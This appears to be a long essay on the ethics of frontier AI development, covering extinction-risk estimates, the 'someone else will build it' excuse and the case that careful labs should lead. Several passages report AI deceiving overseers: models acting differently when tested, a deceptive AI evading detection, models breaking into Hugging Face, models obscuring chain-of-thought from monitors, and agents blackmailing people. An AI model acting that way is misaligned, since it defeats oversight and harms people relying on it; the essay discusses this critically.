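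Forecasters with a proven record, or "superforecasters", are less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 study that Grace and colleagues cite, superforecasters put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, compared with 3% for the experts. But people who forecast elections and wars well may not be as good at forecasting an event that has never happened.

### Researchers who think extinction very unlikely

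Some prominent researchers think even 0.38% is too high. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. LeCun, one of the founders of modern AI, has long argued that a drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would lack it unless someone built it in. Worried researchers answer that an AI doesn't need to want power for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal.

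The same survey of experts found that many knew little about the basic ideas in AI safety, which might explain some low estimates of risk. But people who find an argument unconvincing may also see no reason to read more about it. Scepticism towards people worried about AI was once the majority view. In 2023, 55% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey thought that concerns about future AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research.

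In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written in 2023 during a year of safety work at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubted that a superintelligence could easily combine vast knowledge with a foolish goal such as making as many paperclips as possible. He argued that education has improved people's goals as well as their abilities, so an AI that had mastered moral philosophy might well question its orders, though he accepted that it might not. His evidence comes from humans, who can usually feel sympathy before they are educated, whereas an AI might understand ethics perfectly without caring about it. Aaronson gave about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

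Under his post, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak, who later joined OpenAI, objected on more technical grounds that some scenarios involve an AI that behaves perfectly until it can seize power, while modern AI does nothing perfectly. His point gained support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and were detected. But Christiano said in Toronto that models already change their behaviour when a situation looks like a test. A deceptive AI could behave imperfectly and still avoid detection if its overseers were bad enough at catching it.

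Aaronson has moved slightly toward Eliezer Yudkowsky's view. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Aaronson wrote that there were now real examples for Yudkowsky's once abstract arguments. He was still not nearly as confident of doom as they were.

### Other dangers

Researchers who dismiss the risk of extinction can still think their work is dangerous. Grace and colleagues asked which of eleven scenarios deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years. Of the respondents, 86% chose the spread of false information, such as faked videos; 73% chose authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people; and 71% chose worsening inequality. Fewer chose a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

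Experts have since made forecasts about concentrated power too. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, they gave roughly a 25% chance that two more of the eight largest democracies would slide into authoritarianism by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. In private, the leaders of AI companies most often tell Axios that they fear someone will use AI to design a pathogen, a danger that comes from human misuse rather than from AI disobeying people.

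These concerns call for different precautions, so a justification that addresses one may not address another. An engineer who fears a rogue AI can say that better alignment will reduce the danger. But a perfectly aligned AI could still put millions of people out of work, and it would serve a dictator more reliably than a misaligned one would.

### How much risk would be acceptable

Aaronson also gave his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He thought it might be as high as 0.02, or 2%. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the risk from AI, which happened to be about 2% as well. But a person's estimate of the risk can be higher than the risk they would accept. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% but would accept no more than 0.1% should want the work to stop until it is safer.

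Nuclear power regulators accept far less risk. Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has aimed to keep reactor accidents from adding more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near a plant already face. At an accidental death rate of about five in 10,000 a year, this comes to one death per two million people a year. If a 2% chance of everyone dying is spread evenly over a century, each person's risk is one in 5,000 a year, or 400 times what that goal allows. Hubinger's 10%, spread over his ten years, is about 20,000 times what it allows.

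To meet the reactor standard, the chance of extinction over a century would have to be below one in 20,000. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about 100 times too high. AI therefore fails this test whether Hubinger or the superforecasters are closer to the truth, and passes only if someone like LeCun is right.

But people accept much larger risks when they get something in return. Traffic kills roughly one American in 8,000 every year, and few Americans want to ban cars. For any one person, Aaronson's 2% risk over a century is less than twice the risk of dying in traffic over the same period. If AI cured diseases, a purely selfish person might well accept that risk.

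That comparison leaves out that road deaths happen separately. Each is a tragedy, but the rest of society survives and can build safer cars. Scott Alexander made much the same reply to Aaronson on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that new technologies are usually a great bet, but that you never stake everything you have, even on a great bet. He conceded that every new technology carries some tiny risk of destroying the world, so we can't rule out taking any risk at all.

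Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and their panel estimated that several AI risks exceed that level even with safeguards. Reactor operators also can't decide for themselves how much danger their neighbours should live with. Aaronson described a bargain he would accept in a thought experiment, but a researcher who builds frontier AI while believing it carries a 2% risk accepts that risk on behalf of eight billion people, most of whom don't know about the bargain.

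## "If we stop, someone else will build it"

A researcher can agree that nobody is entitled to gamble with eight billion lives and still help build frontier AI, because she thinks the gamble will go ahead without her. Geoffrey Hinton gave the best-known statement of this reasoning. He told The New York Times (2023) that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have".

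Hinton called this argument an excuse, which is a weaker defense than a justification. People who make an excuse usually admit that what they did was wrong, or at least regrettable, while people who offer a justification deny that it was wrong. He had already admitted to Nick Bostrom that the prospect of discovery drew him, so thinking himself replaceable was probably not his motive. His departure from Google doesn't show that he had stopped believing the excuse. He later told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he had always planned to retire at 75 and had only timed his exit so that he could speak freely.

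None of this makes it a bad argument. Its premises need checking, and they change with the person or body making it.

### One researcher, one company, one country

For a researcher with a job offer, the argument goes like this:

1. If she turns the job down, the laboratory will hire someone else.
2. That person will do the same work about as well and about as fast.
3. Her refusal would therefore leave the risk of catastrophe almost unchanged.
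4. Taking a job is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than refusing would.
5. So she does nothing wrong by taking it.

The first two premises are about replaceability, an idea that people who choose careers for their social benefit originally used to lower their estimates of their own impact. The EA Forum, a discussion site for such people, borrows an example from 80,000 Hours. A surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations seems to save 100 lives, but if she hadn't become a surgeon, someone else would probably have performed many of them. By the same reasoning, if someone else would have built a researcher's models anyway, she deserves less blame for a dangerous one and less credit for one that cures a disease.

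For a company, the argument becomes:

1. If the company stops training frontier models, its rivals will carry on.
2. They will reach the same capabilities almost as soon, using the customers, staff and chips that it gives up.
3. Stopping would therefore leave the risk almost unchanged.
4. A company acts wrongly only if its conduct makes the outcome worse.
5. So it does nothing wrong by continuing.

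Elon Musk offered a version of this argument in June 2025 to explain why he had started xAI after years of warning about AI. He said he had realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes him but expresses doubt that such reasoning is the main motive at most laboratories. Only Musk's first remark is a premise of the argument, since the second states a preference. He was also deciding whether to add a company to the race, not whether an existing one should leave, so if he had stayed out, nobody would have needed to found a substitute.

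For a country, it runs:

1. If the government bans frontier development at home, other countries will allow it.
2. Their developers will reach the same capabilities almost as soon.
3. The ban would therefore leave the risk almost unchanged.
4. A government acts wrongly only if its policy makes the outcome worse.
5. So it does nothing wrong by allowing the work.

Governments have long used this reasoning to defend arms exports. In July 2002 Tony Blair, then the British prime minister, said that stopping exports would mean that "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". *If I don't do it somebody else will*, on Butterflies and Wheels, presents his remark as a typical bad excuse.

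The first two premises get weaker as the actor gets bigger. A famous laboratory can fill an ordinary engineering post from its many applicants. If a whole company stopped, its customers could switch to a rival within days, but a rival three months behind would still need up to three months to reach the same frontier. Very few countries could replace the United States, where the three leading companies are based, and people usually mention only China.

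The excuse that someone else will build it works best for the people with the least influence, because bigger actors can also change what others do. A junior engineer can't make Google slow down, but a government can sign treaties and restrict chip sales. A government that treats other countries' conduct as fixed is therefore overlooking its main power.

### Philosophers on the same excuse

Bernard Williams described a case very like the researcher's in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering for it. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons. The chemist replies that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival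 who has no such scruples and would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

Utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences for people's well-being, seems to imply that George should accept the job. Williams disagreed. He held that "each of us is specially responsible for what he does", more than for what others do. If George must take the job because of his rival's zeal, then the rival's ambitions determine what George does with his life, and George's opposition to these weapons becomes just one more preference to weigh. Williams called this an attack on George's integrity, meaning the connection between a person's deepest commitments and his actions.

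Williams didn't think people should always put their integrity first. In his companion case, a traveller called Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty prisoners. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one, and the prisoners beg him to accept. Williams supposed that Jim probably should. But he added that if Jim refused and the captain said Jim had left him with no alternative, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". An AI company makes a similar claim when it says its rivals leave it no alternative. The company still decides whether to continue, even though its rivals may have given it a strong reason to do so.

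George has a better excuse than most AI researchers. If he took the job, he would slow the weapons research down, because the man who would otherwise take it would work harder. Frontier laboratories hire unusually good people and often pay them partly in shares, so a new recruit is more likely to speed the work up.

Jonathan Glover, who was more sympathetic than Williams to judging acts by their consequences, examined the excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He too begins with a scientist considering weapons work. He observes that if the excuse is good enough for the scientist, it is hard to see which wicked job it wouldn't cover, since somebody can always be found to work as a hired killer or a torturer.

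In Glover's best-known example, 100 armed bandits raid a village of 100 people, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that where harm comes in degrees, a person who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm, rather than none. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

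The principle refutes the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter, but not the claim that someone else would do the job, because Glover's story has no 101st bandit waiting to replace one who drops out. Glover answers the second claim by pointing to side effects. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful, while the replacement might not have done anything useful otherwise. Refusing on principle may also slightly lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Anyone who takes the job intending to do it slowly has to deceive an employer every day, and that habit is hard to confine to one part of life.

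Glover admits that these effects won't always be enough. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might still do best to take the job. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on Glover's paper, summarizes his view as holding that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference. If "consequence" means the difference between acting and not acting, a fully replaceable person's act may have hardly any. Butterflies and Wheels is therefore too quick to conclude that even theories that judge acts by their consequences can't justify the excuse.

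Derek Parfit accepted that meaning of "consequence" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) but denied that it settles whether an act is wrong. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference, given what the other did. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did wrong, so he held that an act which harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. To avoid including everyone on Earth in the group that does the harm, he limited it to the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

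Frontier companies resemble the two shooters fairly closely. Several are racing at once, and each can truthfully say that the others would carry on if it stopped, but that doesn't excuse any of them if what they are doing together is wrong. A single job applicant resembles the shooters less, because the runner-up for her post hasn't started doing the work. Parfit's principle does apply to her once she joins the thousands of people already doing it.

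### How large "almost no difference" can be

The third premise is that refusing would leave the risk *almost* unchanged. Suppose someone's work would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point if nobody could replace her, and a replacement would raise it by 90% as much. By joining, she adds 0.1 percentage points. With about 8.2 billion people alive, that comes to 8.2 million expected deaths, nearly the population of New York City.

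The sum can also allow for good she might do. Let *h* be the risk her work would add if she were irreplaceable, *r* the share of that work a replacement would do, and *s* the amount by which her safety work would cut the risk, beyond anything the replacement would achieve. Then

expected deaths from joining = 8.2 billion × [(1 − *r*) × *h* − *s*].

Keeping *h* at one percentage point gives these results:

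| Share a replacement would do (*r*) | Expected deaths if she does no safety work | Expected deaths if her safety work cuts the risk by 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 million | 36.9 million |
| 90% | 8.2 million | 4.1 million |
| 99% | 820,000 | 3.3 million fewer |
| 100% | none | 4.1 million fewer |
| 105% | 4.1 million fewer | 8.2 million fewer |

The last row is George's situation, in which his replacement would do more harm than he would. The right-hand column changes from millions of deaths at 90% to millions of lives saved at 99%, though a hiring manager might describe someone at either figure as "easily replaced".

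One percentage point is a plausible figure for a company but far too high for an ordinary employee. Suppose 10,000 people together create a 10% risk of extinction. Evan Hubinger expects at least that much risk within a decade. The average contribution is then a thousandth of a percentage point, or 82,000 expected deaths. If 90% of that contribution would be replaced when an employee left, the figure falls to 8,200. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead of Hubinger's 10% lowers it to about 310.

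An average can mislead about how much one person adds, as Parfit showed with an imagined rescue. Four people standing on a platform are enough to raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, he can claim an average of 20 lives, but he has added nothing and could have saved ten other people elsewhere. An AI lab's 10,000th employee may also add nothing, or she may find the bug that was holding up a training run.

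Parfit's reasoning implies that even a one-in-a-million effect on the risk is worth considering. He wrote that "when the stakes are very high, no chance, however small, should be ignored." In his example, a nuclear engineer may ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person but not the same chance of killing a million.

A better objection is that no one can measure how much a particular engineer adds to the risk of extinction, and the safety term may not even be positive. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products, and that studying dangerous abilities in a laboratory can inspire colleagues to build them. But anyone who could raise humanity's chances of survival by even a hundredth of a percentage point would save 820,000 lives in expectation. A particular person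 can't use this arithmetic to decide whether to take a job, but with so many lives at stake, making "almost no difference" to the risk is not a reason to stop considering the question.

### Slow replacements and faster rivals

Few people push the frontier of AI forward, and the second-best candidate for such a role can be much worse than the best. A company that offers $100 million to poach one researcher evidently doesn't think the next candidate would do nearly as well. Some worried researchers may therefore be wrong to assume that an equally able and less careful person would take their place.

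If OpenAI replaces an employee who leaves by hiring from Google, Google then has a vacancy to fill. The chain ends only when someone enters the field from outside or a post stays empty. A departure may therefore hurt the field as a whole even when it has no noticeable effect on the lab the employee left.

Hinton's excuse also leaves out timing. Others were working on neural networks, so somebody would probably have made his discoveries eventually, but perhaps later. If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, delaying that moment by one day adds about 2.2 million years of human life in expectation. That figure excludes the benefit of any safety research done that day and the harm from any cure that arrives a day late.

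When a laboratory releases a strong model, it shows its rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to spend more. The argument, applied to companies, overlooks this because it treats the rivals' speed as fixed. Musk says he helped to found OpenAI partly because of Larry Page's attitude at Google, and he later founded xAI because AI was happening anyway. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor to worry about and the next founder more evidence that the race couldn't be stopped. The strength of this effect depends on the details of the race, but if it exists at all, a company that leaves relieves some of the pressure on its rivals as well as handing them its customers.

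### Inevitability that depends on belief

Ten companies might all keep building AI even though each would gladly stop if it expected the other nine to stop. Each expects the others to continue, so all ten continue, and every prediction is correct. Each company is right that the others would carry on if it stopped, but wrong if it concludes that someone will build it whatever happens, because all ten would stop if they could trust one another.

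Glover describes a similar mechanism that he calls a spiral. When people lose confidence in a currency they stop buying it, which lowers confidence further. Nobody can tell in advance how many sellers it takes to start a collapse, so a single sale may matter more than it seems to. Beliefs about AI may work the same way. A prominent researcher who takes a job because he thinks AI is inevitable makes it look slightly more inevitable to the next recruit, and one who refuses may have the opposite effect. Glover conceded that most people are too little known for their example to count for much. But even a little-known recruit who accepts a post that someone else turned down on principle makes it true that the refusal changed nothing.

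Some developers may want to build superintelligence whatever anyone else does, and an offer to stop together wouldn't change their plans. Watching the race doesn't distinguish them from developers who race only because their rivals do, since both are racing. Observers would have to find out what each developer would do if the others verifiably stopped. Few people have tried to find this out, although the July 2026 statement showed that employees of competing companies share the worry.

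*Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, from the same companion site to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that a company which feels forced to race "should be begging world leaders" to end the race. If the company instead lobbies against rules that would bind every developer, it makes it more likely that someone else would build the technology if it stopped.

### Whether a rule against it has exceptions

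Williams and Parfit challenge the fourth premise, that an act is wrong only if it makes things worse. Two people also debated it at length on an online forum while arguing about Anthropic. The critic held that a plain moral rule forbids building a doomsday machine, just as one forbids murder, and that other people breaking the rule is no defence. If several gangs are planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong to try to kill him yourself by a method slightly less likely to succeed.

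The defender replied that a would-be murderer's victim normally lives if the murderer holds back, but if one lab holds back, another may kill everyone anyway. He compared the lab to a surgeon, who may perform a dangerous operation on a dying patient. He agreed that a developer would be reckless to go ahead if it alone could cause extinction and stopping would remove the danger. But no single company can remove the danger by stopping, so he thought each should do whatever lowers the overall risk, even if that means building the technology.

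Surgeons need consent, the critic answered. Operating on a dying stranger against her will is wrong even if the odds favour it.

When pressed further, the critic described two kinds of company that might be tolerable, or at least only morally murky. One would announce loudly that it was building a potential doomsday machine and lobby hard for governments to shut down its whole industry. The other would never develop or release frontier capabilities, and its staff would promise not to do so elsewhere. The defender took this as a concession that the rule has exceptions, which left them arguing about how good a reason has to be. A third participant disagreed, saying that announcing the danger and inviting the world to stop you is closer to asking for permission and doesn't improve the outcome the way a good safety technique does.

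The defender was right that the rule isn't absolute, and a case from Parfit supports him. Someone has tricked a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and you can save another person's life only by an act that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thought you should do it, since the poisoned man loses almost nothing and the other person lives. But the case works because the man's death is certain and the gain is definite, whereas nobody at an AI laboratory knows that humanity is doomed without that laboratory.

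Another reason the critic treated the prohibition as a rule is that people predict consequences badly and can usually find a complicated argument for what they already want to do. An employee whose shares will make her rich if she stays is a poor judge of whether she is an exception to it.

Glover gives the best reply to those who would refuse on principle. He admires people who live by Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's maxim that a brave person takes no part in the lie, even if the lie comes to rule the world without him. But he thinks that avoiding personal wrongdoing is self-indulgent when others suffer for it. We can admire someone's character without thinking he chose correctly. So if a researcher were certain that her presence would prevent a disaster, refusing would be hard to defend. But being replaceable can't give her that certainty, because it means only that someone much like her would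 do the job if she didn't.

### Taking part without making a difference

A gang planning a robbery has two drivers available and uses one. The robbery would have gone ahead without him, but nobody thinks this makes him innocent. He is complicit, which means that he knowingly took part in a wrong that others committed with him. A person can therefore be complicit without changing the outcome. Someone who publishes a warning about superintelligence may inspire a reader to found a laboratory, and so speed up what she feared, but she isn't complicit because she hasn't joined in building it.

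Complicity comes in degrees. An engineer who makes models more capable contributes more directly to the danger than someone who sells subscriptions, and a person who thinks the danger is real has less excuse than a colleague who has never thought about it. An employee who argues against a reckless decision is less complicit than one who stays quiet, but she is still complicit if she continues the work.

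But an engineer is complicit only if her laboratory is doing something wrong. If the laboratory is right to build its models, perhaps because doing so reduces the total danger, she is helping with something worthwhile. The argument from complicity rules out the excuse that a replaceable employee needn't concern herself with the company's conduct. It doesn't show that the conduct is wrong.

### When the argument works

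The argument works best for someone whose replacement would arrive quickly, do the job about as well and be no less careful, and whose refusal nobody would notice. She must also not be undermining a joint effort to stop. An accountant at a large laboratory may meet all of these conditions, and a junior engineer on a big team may come close. A star researcher almost certainly doesn't, and a company at the front of the field has a much harder case to make than the accountant or the junior engineer. Even the accountant's case depends on the fourth premise, which both Williams and Parfit reject.

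When this argument does work, it removes one objection to a researcher taking the job, that she would be making things worse, but it doesn't give her a reason to take it. She may have other reasons, such as the salary or her interest in the problems, but she then has to ask whether they justify work she thinks might end in catastrophe.

The argument also allows a researcher to refuse. If joining a laboratory does no harm because someone else would do the same work, then staying away does no harm either. She can't claim both that her presence makes no difference and that the world needs her there. If she claims she is needed, she has to show that she would do the job better than the person who would otherwise get it.

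## The argument that careful developers should lead

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each thought advanced AI would turn out better if they helped build it. This claim is stronger than the claim that somebody else would build it anyway, because a founder has to show that a new company would do more good than the harm it causes by intensifying the race.

People who think careful developers should lead point to four possible benefits. A careful company with strong models can study how such models go wrong. Rivals may copy its precautions, and governments may listen to it because it builds the technology. It can also use powerful AI to protect people against other people's AI.

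A company can achieve most of these aims without being in first place, so the arguments for keeping up with the leaders may not justify trying to overtake them. Safety researchers need models close to the best, which a laboratory a few months behind can provide. A company that hopes to set an example has to succeed, since others are unlikely to copy a failing one, and it probably has to be large before governments will listen. Neither requires it to lead. Defence comes closest to requiring a lead, but only over attackers, not over every other laboratory.

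### Each founder's fear of the last company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg was already worried about AI, and in 2011 he called it the greatest risk of the century. Asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he said it might be 5% or 50% and that nobody had a good estimate. He also thought it was hard to make a machine safe before anyone knew how it would work, an early version of the case for doing safety research on real systems. TIME reports that he used to tell job applicants about the risks to see how they reacted.

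Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The Oxford Martin School quotes Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, as saying that Google's offer wasn't the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn cautioned that he hadn't been privy to the negotiations.

The founders of OpenAI saw DeepMind under Google as the danger. Habryka's *OpenAI email archives* collects their messages from court filings and OpenAI's own posts. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He didn't explain what was wrong with Google or why a new group would be more careful, although a month later he proposed that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

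The fear of DeepMind came from Musk, who wrote in February 2016 that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In a September 2017 email, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk they shared his worry that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But they also objected that the company structure Musk wanted would give him a path to absolute control over AGI. They had founded OpenAI with Musk less than two years earlier to prevent a dictatorship. They admitted that they hadn't pressed the question of control because they had let the prospect of financial returns drive their decisions.

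Nando de Freitas, who reported to Hassabis at DeepMind at the time, dismissed most of the emails' claims about the company as "absolute rubbish". He told The Decoder that his colleagues were simply scientists, and that Musk had abused their openness. Neither man is a neutral witness, since de Freitas was defending old friends and Musk was recruiting against a competitor. But if de Freitas is right, the fear used to justify OpenAI was largely mistaken.

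OpenAI made the argument company policy in its 2018 Charter. The company wrote that to deal with AGI's effects on society, it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

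OpenAI's charter promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. This follows from the argument that a careful developer should lead. By that argument, it doesn't matter which careful developer leads, and a second one close behind only makes the first hurry. But OpenAI would have decided for itself which projects counted as safety-conscious.

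Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company wrote that a major reason it exists is that safety research on frontier systems requires an institution that can both work with large models and "prioritize safety". It named no rival, but several of its founders had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI. OpenAI could already work with large models, so the founders evidently didn't think its priorities were right.

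Each of these founders judged their own group to be the careful one. They may have been right, but a careless, self-confident founder would have said the same. Also, if the people most worried about safety leave a company to start a better one, the company they leave may become less careful.

### Which safety research needs the strongest models

Anthropic has said it works at the frontier partly because the worst dangers may appear only in systems near human level. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to know whether any method still works as models grow. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it would probably require experiments on them. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

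The record is mixed, as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) shows. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind demonstrated it in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, without a large language model. Its value became clear on large models, where it produced assistants that follow instructions and that people would pay for. Anthropic acknowledged that safety researchers argue over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, and answered that it was, since later methods built on it. One of those was Constitutional AI, in which a model helps to train itself by judging answers against written principles. Both sides can be right about RLHF, because a model that does what people ask is safer in some ways and also sells far better.

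Chain-of-thought monitoring depended more heavily on frontier work. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and overseers can read those steps for signs of bad intentions. Nobody could have used the method before reasoning models existed, and those models were a large jump in capability.

Other safety research needed much less capable models. Before starting Anthropic, some of its staff had worked out how parts of image-recognition models function, and they then extended the approach to small language models. Weaker models are the better choice for research that deliberately trains models to deceive. Anthropic planned to do this with models too weak to do harm, and said it would not do it with models capable of serious harm.

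Anthropic argued that outsiders can't do the rest of this research, because it requires inspecting and retraining a model, not just sending it questions. This argument was stronger in March 2023 than it is now. Developers of capable open-weight models have published the models' internal numbers, so anyone can download, inspect and retrain them. For the strongest models, a company could give outside researchers deeper access, or a government could require it. The research argument shows that careful people need to work on frontier models, but not that they need to own the company that makes them.

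Only a frontier developer is likely to produce early evidence that frontier AI development should stop. Anthropic wrote that if alignment proves practically impossible, its job will be to show this and sound the alarm. It also warned that the most dangerous situation might look like the safest until very powerful systems exist. A company in that position would have to tell its investors, based on signs it expects to be subtle, that its main product must not be built.

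### What Pachocki argues in "An Alien Mind"

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He and a colleague stayed at the office, wondering how to alert the world. They kept developing such machines, and his essay is the fullest explanation any OpenAI leader has given for doing so.

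He says that around 2017 OpenAI concluded that progress came mainly from computing power. It then sought far more computing power than it had planned, believing this was the only way to be at the frontier and "influence the impacts of AGI". He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, saying that OpenAI directs its research towards it because "we believe it is the only way to remain at the frontier". But he adds that he doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is "the right collective action" for the field, especially in the short term.

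Pachocki is candid about the dilemma. He thinks the field shouldn't rush, but that a company that wants to stay in front must pursue the thing that would make everyone rush. Whether that justifies OpenAI's choice depends on what it does with its position. In 2017, OpenAI wanted to be at the frontier to have influence. In 2026, Pachocki hopes that an automated researcher will help solve alignment, and that OpenAI can find ways to keep people involved as AI improves itself.

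AI companies have some control over where the field goes. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but chooses not to prioritise it, because automated AI research and automated alignment research seem more urgent. However, an AI that can do alignment research can probably do most other AI research too. Pachocki describes progress in alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress, and gives RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring as examples.

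He reports that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, and that supervision may teach the models to tidy up what they write. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. So frontier research created one of the field's main safety tools and is now making it less reliable, but researchers could hardly have discovered the problem without studying the newest models.

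He thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he expects some future agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with, tricking or blackmailing people. Powerful, aligned AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents as they act. But he insists this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and says no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

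Pachocki writes of dangers from *other* AI, and if that AI is coming whatever OpenAI does, better defences are worth having. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular because its answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. That criticism is a little too quick, since a country that builds air defences because its neighbour is building bombers isn't reasoning in a circle.

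The argument becomes circular if OpenAI's own progress brings the attackers' models closer. It also assumes a solution to alignment, the problem it is meant to help with. The defender has to be an aligned AI, and Pachocki says nobody yet knows how to align such systems reliably. An unaligned defender with access to every power station could itself be a threat.

Defence also depends more on how long a developer's lead lasts than on how fast AI advances. Suppose a laboratory's model finds serious flaws in common software six months before attackers have a model that good, and repairing the flaws takes four months. The defenders finish with two months to spare. If everyone developed AI twice as fast, the attackers would catch up in three months, but hospitals and water companies might still need four to install the repairs. AI can write the repairs faster, but people still have to test them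 and find a time to shut down the old system.

Even a developer with the best model can't counter some threats by itself. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) writes that no AI laboratory can ensure a good future alone, and gives the example of an engineered pathogen, which calls for countermeasures across society.

Pachocki promises that OpenAI will withhold further scaling "as needed", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. He doesn't say what finding would require a slowdown. On the day he published, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. According to Kahn, the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and admitted that it didn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

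### Whether rivals and governments followed

In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain levels of ability only if they met safety standards. It published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

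OpenAI and Google published their safety policies after Anthropic, which suggests copying, but they might have produced something similar without it. A nonprofit that tests models, now called METR, was promoting such policies to the whole field, and before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading developers to publish theirs. Anthropic's example most likely helped, partly because a government can more easily ask for a kind of document that already exists. But companies can also copy Anthropic when it loosens its commitments, as it did in 2026.

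Written policies are also easy to copy. Declining a contract is harder, and here the evidence is worse for the argument. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American government unrestricted use of its models for military purposes. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on 28 February. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, so customers may have rewarded the refusal, but it did not stop Anthropic's nearest rival from taking the contract.

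Altman thought from the start that a laboratory would give its founders a hearing with governments. In June 2015 he advised Musk to delay a letter about AI regulation until their new project was under way, when it could be presented as the view of someone doing the work. Leading developers now ask for rules. According to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI within the American government, modelled on the organisation that oversees stockbrokers. Pachocki wants mandatory safety standards, enforced by outside auditors or public agencies.

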